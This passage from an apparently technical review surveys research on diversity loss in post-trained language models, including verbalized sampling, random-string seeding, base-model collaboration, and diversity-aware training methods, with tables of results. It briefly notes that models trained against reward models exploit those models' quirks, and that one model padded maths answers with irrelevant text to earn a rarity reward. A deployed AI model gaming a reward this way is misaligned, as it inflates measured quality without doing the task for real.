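| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced about 60% of that gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. In human ratings, however, the plain list made little difference for poems and stories, which suggests that the probabilities mattered more there. The basic verbalized sampling prompt lowered quality slightly, especially in smaller models. Two variants, one that has the model reason first and one that spreads the request over several turns, avoided most of that loss.

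Embedding diversity can also rise without the model becoming less repetitive from one conversation to the next. The 30 answers to each prompt came from six lists of five. Suppose a model tells the same joke all 30 times it is asked for one, and writes the same five unrelated jokes every time it is asked for five. Switching to lists raises the average distance between its answers from 0 to 0.83, although every user gets the same list. Even so, the model can evidently write four more jokes than it gives when asked for one.

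An independent comparison casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions a model found when it could list up to 100. With the instruction in the user's prompt, GPT-4o found 92.8% when it only listed answers and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. With the instruction in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues had put it, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%. Asking for probabilities helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 1 to 6 percentage points. The placement of the instruction usually mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities.

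Zhang and colleagues' own results on questions such as "Name a US state" are similar. In 100 attempts, direct requests produced 10% of the valid answers, plain lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. The probabilities seem more useful in generating training data. The team had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems by each method and fine-tuned smaller models on each set. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% without the extra training, 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

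The paper's most direct evidence about recovery comes from testing the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on poems after each stage of post-training. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout, or two thirds of the base level.

The weights are the same under both prompts, so the model never lost the ability to write the extra poems. Most of what DPO removed was therefore missing only from the default answers. The remaining third was already missing after SFT. Some of it may have been bad poems, since the figures don't separate good poems from bad, and some may be a real loss.

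### Whether the stated distribution is the model's own

In verbalized sampling, the model writes its probabilities as text, and these numbers can differ greatly from how often it gives each answer. In the paper's opening illustration, a model asked directly for a coffee joke tells the same one five times. When it instead lists five jokes with their probabilities, that joke isn't among them, and the probabilities add up to 47%.

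The team's best evidence for a link to pretraining comes from Claude 4 Sonnet. Direct requests for a US state produced California 95% of the time. When the team instead asked for a probability distribution over the states and averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials, the averages were close to the states' relative frequencies in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12).

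This might mean the pretraining distribution survives in the model and the prompt exposes it. But a model that knows which states are large and famous could write similar numbers without any access to that distribution. The comparison also covers only one question about well-known places, and it uses word counts from a text collection instead of the probabilities of Claude's base model, which outsiders can't see.

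Either explanation rules out the possibility that the states themselves were erased. The collapsed model fails to choose among them in the proportions it can describe. Misaki and Akiba, researchers at Sakana AI, cite several earlier studies that found the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it.

### A random string as a seed

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, try to close that gap by prompting the model to write a random string and then work out its choice from it. To choose among three options, for instance, a model can add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by three and use the remainder. Each reply contains a single answer and doesn't depend on earlier ones, so users in separate conversations can get different answers.

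The method works even if the string isn't perfectly random. Suppose a model generates a string and flips a coin by checking whether the sum of its character codes is even, and each character independently has a 70% chance of an even code. The chance of an even sum is 70% with one character but 50.005% with ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version for independent characters, and a second theorem for strings in which each character depends on the ones before it.

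They tested five models on coin flips and similar choices, with 100 replies per experiment and ten repetitions. The table shows how far the replies were from the requested distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) and multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, but even a random number generator doesn't score zero, because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly.

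| Choice | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, with string | DeepSeek-R1, plain | DeepSeek-R1, with string | Random number generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin with odds of 30 to 70 | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Three equal options | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three options at 10, 20 and 70% | 113.1 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one at 36% and eight at 8% | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

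Without the string, GPT-4o scored 117.3 on the biased coin, the same score a model would get by answering "tails" every time. With the string, it came close to the requested odds. DeepSeek-R1 also did well when given a fresh random string from outside, so it mainly lacked a source of randomness when choosing. Smaller models, typically those under 8 billion parameters, may get the arithmetic wrong. A model can also go wrong by using only the string's first character, which may be nearly the same every time.

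Unlike a coin flip, an open-ended request has no known set of options, so the model has to supply them. Misaki and Akiba tested the string method on such requests using NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt are distinct. On its curated prompts, DeepSeek-R1 gave 4.7 distinct answers out of eight when told to be diverse and 6.2 with the string method. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.6, with about the same usefulness score as the string method. On prompts from real conversations, the string method raised the count from 3.4 to 5.3 and also increased usefulness.

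In its written reasoning, the model usually listed candidate answers and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often wrote a template and filled in each part separately. The post-trained model produced the candidates itself, which is good evidence that it still had them. However, the list may leave out unusual ideas that the base model would have produced, and these tests didn't include a base model.

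### Borrowing from the base model

Some methods get more variety by bringing back the base model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from the base and chat versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The base version gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the chat version 2.58, but the base version's average reward was 1.28 and the chat version's was 7.62.

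Their method, BACo, writes a single answer with both models and can switch between them at each word boundary. The best version uses these rules:

1. If the chat model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, take the token from the chat model.
2. Otherwise, look at the base model's most likely token. If its probability is below a threshold γ, take the token from the base model.
3. If not, take it from the chat model.

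The base model therefore supplies words where many continuations are plausible, and the chat model supplies the structure and the predictable stretches. Raising γ increases the base model's share of the words. That share is highest at the start of an answer and then declines. Yang and colleagues also found the largest drop in the branching factor after alignment at the start of an answer.

Wang and colleagues varied γ and measured the area of the quality-diversity plane that the method covered, averaged over many pairs of metrics. On NoveltyBench, BACo scored 0.474, compared with 0.200 for the chat model and 0.142 for the base model at various temperatures. Combining two chat models under the same rules scored only 0.014, so the gain depends on the base model. The switching rules matter less to this score, since choosing between the base and chat models at random scored 0.451. But random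 switching mostly varied the wording, while the rules also varied the meaning.

Four expert annotators compared BACo with the chat model on NoveltyBench. They found BACo's set of answers more diverse for 79% of prompts and rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the chat model. A reward model had scored the two about equally, which is another sign that reward models can score less typical text too low. On real conversations, BACo's answers were more diverse for only 64% of prompts.

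The effect can also be modest at a fixed quality. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Wang and colleagues chose γ so that BACo's average reward matched that of min-p sampling. The share of answer pairs with a similarity below 0.6 was 15% for BACo and 8% for min-p, so the two answers in most pairs still resembled each other.

BACo is strong evidence that variety and quality can coexist in one system. It is much weaker evidence that the chat model has kept its variety, because the unusual words come from a separate base model, which could supply them even if the chat model had lost every unusual idea. The results do suggest that the chat model can continue sensibly from openings it would rarely produce, as it did when Banayeeanzade and colleagues' oracle filter picked its first two tokens. The method requires access to the base model, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

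### When instructions stop working

The methods described so far recover variety by asking a model for more answers of its own choosing. Users often want something more specific, such as an email in their own style or the likely reply of a particular survey respondent. In-context steerability is a model's ability to use information in the prompt to override its usual tendencies and produce a different distribution of outputs. A model can have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable, in which case the narrow default is only a small problem for its users.

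Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested whether post-training preserves this ability. They built a suite of more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting one person's judgements from earlier examples. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and gave each instruction-tuned model the prompt format that worked best for it.

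Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. After tuning, examples in the prompt could therefore still draw out the models' existing knowledge, but they were often less effective at moving the models' output away from its default.

However, much of the damage is overconfidence. In one task, Gemma 3 predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey after seeing up to 21 of their other answers. Instruction tuning reduced its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the tuned model put almost all of its probability on its best guess, so the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to under 2% (the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10).

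The remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many sample outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. Because any of many valid outputs could come first, the model gets the lowest loss on the first output by giving each one a probability that matches how often it occurs. For later outputs, it gets the lowest loss by updating those probabilities based on the earlier ones.

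To measure variety, Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks on which a program can check validity, and counted the distinct valid ones. They also measured how far the models' answer distributions were from targets such as the spread of opinion in a survey. These are averages over the three models:

| Model | Distinct valid outputs, description only | Distinct valid outputs, description and three examples | Divergence from target distribution |
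|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning of the base model | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning of the instruction-tuned model | 33.4 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

Given only a description, the base models mostly wrote invalid outputs. Given three examples as well, they produced twice as many distinct valid outputs as the instruction-tuned models. So examples in the prompt weren't enough to restore the instruction-tuned models' variety, at least in this format. The team didn't compare them with verbalized sampling.

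The last row gives the best evidence of what remained in the instruction-tuned models. One training pass over about 39,000 sequences brought them to roughly the base models' level or better. This doesn't prove that the variety was still there, because retraining adds information. But the new data are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so the models probably already had most of the content they needed and learned to spread their probability over it.

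However, Spectrum-Tuned models performed only about as well as base models on standard tests, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. In human evaluations on open-ended chat prompts, the Spectrum-Tuned Gemma 3 gave more distinct valid answers than its base model on one set of prompts and did not differ significantly on another. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering a distribution may be fundamentally in tension, in which case developers may need separate models.

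### "Can't" and "won't"

Sorensen and colleagues compared finished models, whose training differed in many ways, but Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and measured the change in steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions at opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six such values, then tested them on questions held out from training.

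At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model some questions neutrally and others with an explicit instruction to favor one end of the value. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both ends. A model that always chose the same side would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

The models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more gradually, and in Llama 3.1 it ended near zero. When steering failed, the model chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. SFT, DPO and RLHF all had this effect, and with DPO and RLHF it was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

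Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the models couldn't tell which action matched the instruction or because they could tell but didn't choose it. They gave the models the same questions and descriptions, but asked only which action expressed the described value. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering had failed, so not recognizing the matching action was a much more common problem than recognizing it but not choosing it.

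The models may have lost less than that suggests. Training had rewarded the same side on every question of this form, so the models may have kept choosing it on the recognition test regardless of what they knew about the two values. Some checkpoints that no longer selected the opposing action could still write an argument for it. But steerability in free-form answers also declined with further training, so the damage wasn't confined to the multiple-choice format.

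In their final experiment, Dierking and colleagues took the Llama 3.1 models whose steerability had fallen to near zero and fine-tuned them on recognition questions for both ends of each value. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both exceeded 90% on held-out questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may be transfer between related tasks. Still, such a quick recovery is hard to explain if training had erased the models' knowledge of the opposing view.

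The near-zero scores show that the loss of variety can extend beyond a model's default answer. A developer could restore the opposing view with a little more training, but a user who can only write prompts would have practically no way to get it. The scores don't predict how steerable a commercial assistant will be, because the training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided and deployed models learn from many objectives at once.

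## Whether new training methods escape the trade-off

Several teams have tried to train models so that their ordinary answers stay varied and users don't need special prompts to recover the variety. Each team reports more diversity with little or no loss of quality. Such a result could mean that the method pushes the quality-diversity frontier outward, or that it picks another point on a frontier that developers could already reach with easier methods.

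### What counts as an outward shift

Developers can already trade quality for diversity by adjusting the sampling temperature or the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a DPO model gives three distinct answers per prompt at a quality of 8 out of 10, and raising the temperature gives five at a quality of 7. A new method would improve on this trade-off if it gave five distinct answers at a quality of 8, but not if it gave five at a quality of 7, because a user can already get that by raising the temperature.

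A model trained against a reward model also learns to exploit that reward model's quirks, so the reward model's scores overstate the model's quality. A method therefore escapes the known trade-off only if it produces more diverse outputs than a baseline with tuned temperature and KL strength, at equal quality as measured by a judge not used in training. This would show that the baseline was not at the limit of combined quality and diversity, though such a limit may still exist.

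An early alternative to the usual penalty seems to adjust the trade-off more than escape it. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) replaces the reverse KL divergence in DPO with other divergences. It concludes that reverse KL typically gives the best alignment performance but reduces diversity, and that the other divergences balance the two differently.

### Favouring unusual good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changes only the pairs of answers that DPO learns from:

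1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the answers whose scores lie within ρ% of the top of the range in one pool, and those within ρ% of the bottom in another.
3. Take the most unusual answer from the top pool as the preferred one.
4. Take the least unusual answer from the bottom pool as the rejected one.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers. An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare among the samples, or if a language model picks it out as unusual.

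The first test asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation, in a fixed format. In 10,000 attempts, the starting model produced about 1,100 different valid values per attribute. DPO on pairs the model generated during training reduced this to about 850, while DivPO increased it to about 5,400. ArmoRM, a reward model not used in this training, scored the outputs of both trained models about equally. But training and testing used the same single prompt, and the validity check covered only the format, so an invented city would count as valid.

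In the second test, the model was given new titles and listed five words for a story with each title. The paper's summary reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity with similar win rates. That increase is at ρ = 30%, where DivPO produced 54.3 unique words in 16 answers and DPO produced 31.1. But at that setting, DivPO's win rate against the starting model was 68%, compared with 84% for DPO. At ρ = 10%, where the win rates match, DivPO produced 34.3 unique words, 10% more than DPO. ArmoRM was used both to choose the training pairs and to judge these wins.

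Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the starting model's temperature, and report that DivPO's outputs were more diverse than any baseline's at the same quality. The advantage was small once the starting model turned the words into full stories. At ρ = 20%, 16 stories based on the DivPO model's words contained 784 unique words, compared with 766 when the starting model had also chosen the words. The DivPO-based stories had a slightly lower average reward.

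DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) rewards variety directly. In the version Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier groups those with the same meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. The algorithm multiplies this by the reward model's score and applies a GRPO update.

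Suppose the model writes four equally funny jokes, and two of them use the same pun. Those two have a diversity score of 2/3, and the others score 1. The two repeated jokes get a lower reward than the group's average, so the update makes them less likely. If there are only two ideas, with qualities of 1 and 0.8, their rewards are equal when the better one appears 56% of the time. But the diversity bonus doesn't always preserve weaker ideas. If ten ideas of quality 1 each appear 10% of the time, each gets a reward of 0.9, so an idea of quality 0.8 would disappear.

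The same multiplication could do harm when a question has only one right answer. If seven of eight responses give that answer, each has a diversity score of 1/7, while the lone wrong response has a score of 1. The wrong response then earns a higher reward unless the reward model scores it less than a seventh as high as a right one. This can't happen in mathematics with an answer key, where wrong answers earn zero.

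Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts with either DARLING or GRPO. The DARLING version won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and the GRPO version won 48.7%. On NoveltyBench, the DARLING version gave 5.49 distinct answers per prompt and the GRPO version gave 2.08, compared with 5.28 for the starting model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on both measures. DARLING produced higher quality and diversity than GRPO at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the main quality tests, and neither had supplied the training reward.

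Part of DARLING's quality gain comes from omitting a step of standard GRPO rather than from rewarding diversity. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies noise when the scores are close together. Omitting this step from plain GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6%, which accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point gain. It raised the number of distinct answers only to 2.28, so the diversity gain comes from the new reward. On another benchmark's hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1% and standard GRPO's was 33.9%, a difference within the margins of error.

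The diversity test is less independent than the quality test, because the classifier learned from the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's own classifier. This matters in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet and tells the model to leave out its reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but a shopper would see the same suggestion twice.

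The mathematics results are stronger evidence. The team trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on contest problems, using a program to check the answers. With the 4B model, average pass@1 was 14.3% before training, 23.4% after GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING. Pass@128 was 50.2%, 53.4% and 61.0%, respectively. DARLING therefore beat the base model even with 128 attempts, where Yue and colleagues had found base models ahead of their RLVR versions. With the 14B model, DARLING led GRPO by 1.9 points with one attempt and 10.2 points with 128.

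### Flattening the distribution over whole answers

A KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's answers probable under the reference model, and it keeps the model's own entropy up. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

expected reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

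where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model and H(π, π_ref) is the average negative log-probability of its answers under the reference model. Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary objective. A larger α adds an entropy bonus of α − β, like the one considered earlier, and the optimum is then the ordinary one with whole answers sampled at a temperature of α/β.

Slocum and colleagues argue that this is safer than raising the temperature of each token, because it preserves the ranking of whole answers. The best answer does stay the most likely one, but gibberish could still take most of the total probability because there are so many gibberish strings, as can happen with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty. At a temperature of 2, this would happen even if gibberish started with a total probability of one in a million, spread evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ strings. If the method works, it must be because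 a model trained on a limited set of pairs doesn't reach this optimum.

The SPL team trained Mistral 7B Instruct on human preference data and compared SPL at several values of α with DPO at several token temperatures. They report that SPL increased diversity with less loss of quality, based partly on GPT-4o mini's judgements. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories sometimes included fragments of computer code, while SPL at α/β = 2 varied the names and kept the text far more intact. SPL's quality still fell at high values of α.

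Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, approach the problem from the other side. They look for the distribution with the most entropy among those that earn at least as much reward as ordinary RLHF. The solution is proportional to exp(λR), with no reference model. They call this version QEMPO. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model, and its solution is proportional to

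π_ref^(λ₂/(λ₂+1)) × exp(λ₁R/(λ₂+1)).

The QEMPO paper describes its objective as distinct from SPL's, but the two lead to the same loss when training on preference pairs. QEMPO-KL is SPL with α = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, and QEMPO is SPL with β = 0. In the paper's main experiments, QEMPO-KL has α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, which corresponds to a whole-answer temperature of 1.4.

The promise to preserve quality also depends on finding the λ that meets the quality constraint, but the experiments fix λ in advance. When Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, entropy sometimes rose so much that reward fell sharply. They stabilised training by encouraging entropy only for correct answers.

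The main tests used four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. QEMPO scored higher than ordinary preference training on average diversity and on quality in all four, though the quality gains for the two larger models were only 0.02 and 0.04 on a ten-point scale. On the smallest Qwen model, QEMPO matched or beat the baseline on both measures at all five values of λ tested. But the baseline used only one value of β, 0.01, so a better-tuned baseline might close the gap. The baseline also changed diversity by no more than 1.5 points in any model, so there was little new collapse to prevent. GPT-4o judged quality, and GPT-4 had labelled the training data, UltraFeedback, so the quality scores probably reflect some of the same preferences as the training labels.

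The same experiments include a test of SPL by a team that didn't invent it, and the result depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, SPL raised diversity from the baseline's 37.0 to 40.8 at about the same quality, a larger gain than QEMPO's. On Llama 3.1 8B, SPL had the lowest diversity of any method, and its quality of 6.7 was below both the baseline's 7.8 and the starting model's 7.7. QEMPO-KL had more diversity than SPL on that model and a quality of 7.3. Since SPL and QEMPO-KL share a loss, the difference between their results must come from the values of α and β or other training details.

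### Training for coverage

Supervised training can also lose variety, and a higher temperature may not restore it. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human text. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. Very few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text. In a set of programming problems, the tokens that held 90% of a strong model's probability made up less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. Raising the temperature therefore soon shifts too much probability to the many bad tokens, so recall peaks and then falls.

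They therefore propose losses that train for recall, so that users can lower the temperature later if they want precision. One of them, c-Div, multiplies each token's usual loss by Q^(1−α), where Q is the probability the model currently gives the token. With α = 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 6.3 and one with 50% gets 1.3, so the model learns more from improbable tokens. Another, λ-PR, ignores training tokens whose probability under the model is already high enough.

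A perfect learner would gain nothing from c-Div. The c-Div loss stops changing the model when the model's probabilities are proportional to P^(1/α), where P is the distribution of the training text. A perfect model trained in the ordinary way produces the same distribution when sampled at temperature α. Any outward shift must therefore come from how an imperfect model uses its limited capacity.

Verine and colleagues found some evidence of such a shift. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo on human-written stories. At a temperature of 1, recall was 8.9% with the ordinary loss and 12.6% with λ-PR, while precision was nearly the same (81.4% and 81.3%). When they varied the temperature of both, the new losses kept a better balance between precision and recall. They add that these losses can be less stable in training.

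Their results on programming problems are less convincing because they define recall there as pass@100 minus pass@1. This number can rise simply because single attempts get worse. With λ-PR, the recall of Olmo's programs rose from 36.6% to 48.1%, but pass@1 fell from 42.0% to 6.4%. Pass@100, the sum of the two, therefore fell from 78.6% to 54.5%. With c-Div, it fell only to 76.2%. For a larger model with 8 billion parameters, c-Div did raise pass@100, from 47.8% to 51.6%.

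Annotation-anchored training separates the choice of what to write from the writing. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start from the observation that SFT examples teach a model how to respond well but also pass on their own narrow range of subjects. Their method preserves the wider range from pretraining:

1. Before pretraining, another model tags each passage with short descriptions of its content, such as its topic, setting and people.
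2. The new model learns to predict each passage's tags and then the passage.
3. During SFT, the tags stand between the prompt and the example answer, but the loss ignores them, so the model learns to write from a description without learning which descriptions the SFT data favour.
4. When a user sends a prompt, the model first samples tags and then writes an answer to fit them.

This resembles the earlier example of a model that picks one of 64 plans at random and then carries it out steadily.

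The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on about 940,000 examples. They measured the entropy of story features such as the genre, the location and the main character's name. For the 2.5B model, entropy was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with anchoring, so anchoring closed about 85% of the gap. It closed 73% of the gap for the 0.6B model and 56% for the 1B model. When the anchored 2.5B model answered without writing tags first, its entropy fell to 7.01, so most of the extra variety comes from writing the tags.

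Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3% with anchoring and 62.4% without. Anchored models also wrote more diverse stories than SFT models at the same quality across temperatures. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned models on story collections with 5, 14 or 48 topics. The SFT models wrote more varied stories when the training data were more varied, but this effect was much weaker in the anchored models. This supports the view that narrow data cause much of the collapse in SFT.

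### The results side by side

The table gives a result for each method at a quality close to the baseline's or better, if the method has such a result. It also includes SPL's failure on Llama. The baseline for DARLING's chat result is GRPO without the division by standard deviation.

| Method | Model | Task | Quality, baseline to new method | Diversity, baseline to new method | Remaining gap to the raw base model |
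|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Five words for a story | Win rate, 83.5% to 84.1% | Unique words, 31.1 to 34.3 | No comparison |
| DARLING | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Win rate, 52.6% to 55.2% | Distinct answers, 2.28 to 5.49 | No comparison |
| DARLING | Qwen3 4B | Contest mathematics | Pass@1, 23.4% to 26.9% | Pass@128, 53.4% to 61.0% | None; 10.9 points above it |
| SPL, as tested by Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Chat | Judge's score, 7.90 to 7.82 | Average diversity, 37.0 to 40.8 | No comparison |
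| SPL, as tested by Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Judge's score, 7.80 to 6.71 | Average diversity, 38.0 to 37.2 | No comparison |
| QEMPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Judge's score, 7.80 to 7.84 | Average diversity, 38.0 to 39.2 | No comparison |
| λ-PR loss | Olmo 1B | Stories | Precision, 81.4% to 81.3% | Recall, 8.9% to 12.6% | No comparison |
| Annotation-anchored training | New 2.5B model | Stories | Average test accuracy, 62.4% to 62.3% | Entropy of story features, 6.88 to 8.30 | 0.26 below it |

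DARLING's mathematics result comes closest to meeting the standard. Answers were scored against an answer key, so a judge's preferences could not affect the result, and DARLING outperformed GRPO with both one attempt and 128. A higher temperature would probably not have let GRPO catch up, since it barely improved pass@k for Yue and colleagues' RLVR model. DARLING's chat results meet the requirements for temperature and the quality judge, but not the requirement for an independent diversity measure. Annotation-anchored training shows a large shift relative to ordinary SFT, but the same Qwen model wrote the tags, labelled the stories' features and judged their quality.

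These results make it unlikely that standard GRPO and SFT already achieved the best possible trade-off. They provide less evidence about how much of a base model's useful variety a good assistant can keep, because most of the experiments started with instruction-tuned models and measured only the effect of further training.

### Weaknesses that recur

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, though DARLING was also tested at 70 billion. Collapse seems to get worse with size. Springer and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories. So success at 2.5 billion parameters may not carry over to the sizes that companies deploy.

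Odd wording can also raise scores on measures of variety. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model suggested words such as "witness", "global" and "gaze", while DivPO suggested "perspicacious", "aesthete" and "ennui". Some stories written from DivPO's words contain invented words such as "echoicism" and "Chimarera". In this example, 16 DivPO answers had nearly twice as many unique words as DPO's, and ArmoRM gave both sets the same average score. The DARLING team saw an extreme case when it tried rewarding rare four-word sequences in mathematics. The model added text in other languages and remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

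DARLING's large lead on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test, came mostly from criteria such as originality and avoiding cliché. Those are reasonable criteria for a story's quality, but scoring them partly measures diversity again. Having human readers compare whole sets of answers would be a better check.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Besides Pan and colleagues' test of SPL, the DARLING paper includes a new test of DivPO, although three of the paper's authors also worked on DivPO. In that test, DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers and won 43.5% of comparisons, while GRPO gave 2.08 and won 48.7%. On those figures alone, DivPO could still be trading quality for diversity. DivPO and DARLING came from Meta's research laboratory, and several of the people behind annotation-anchored training work at Apple, but the papers describe experiments, not the training of a commercial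 assistant.

The gains may also disappear in later stages of training. Springer and colleagues stopped training after SFT, and found that more SFT examples made ordinary models less varied. In Olmo 3's Instruct route, DPO removed much of the variety that remained after SFT. If a developer added preference training to an anchored model, rewards for whole answers would also change which tags the model chose, and it could learn to pick the same few every time. Excluding the tags from those updates would prevent this, but then training could not steer the model away from bad tags.

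## Tests that would tell a limit from an engineering problem

One training method's failure to preserve variety can't prove that preserving variety must reduce reliability, because an inherent limit would apply to every possible method. For example, Soft Preference Learning (SPL) failed on Llama 3.1, but QEMPO-KL did better on that model with the same loss.

Repeated failures to fix mode collapse are some evidence that it is an inherent trade-off. If a solution were possible and each new remedy had a 30% chance of working, ten independent remedies would all fail only 3% of the time. But remedies tend to share base models, reward models and judges, so one common flaw could make all ten fail.

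A success is more conclusive than a failure. If one model gives valid answers, spreads them evenly and keeps its other skills, that disproves the claim that this is impossible, but only for the tasks on which the model succeeds.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Results are easiest to interpret when researchers know the right distribution in advance, as with the roll of a die. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used several such tasks to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned models built on it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One aligned model had only SFT, one had DPO, one had the full Tulu 3 recipe and one had Meta's own Instruct training.

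When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the aligned models favoured 7. Their answers were much further from an even spread than the base models' answers, with a chi-squared statistic roughly ten or more times as large. The base models also picked 7 most often, so alignment seems to have amplified an existing bias. Few answers from any model were invalid, so the base models gave more evenly spread answers with almost the same rate of valid ones.

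When the models produced lists of ten numbers, the aligned models' overall counts became much more even, but partly because these models avoided repeating a number, as people do. A random list of ten integers from this range most often contains three repeats. The base models' lists also most often had three, while the aligned models' lists most often had none.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts wrote an opponent program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever would beat the most likely one. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely spot. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70B models won minus the percentage they lost.

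| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

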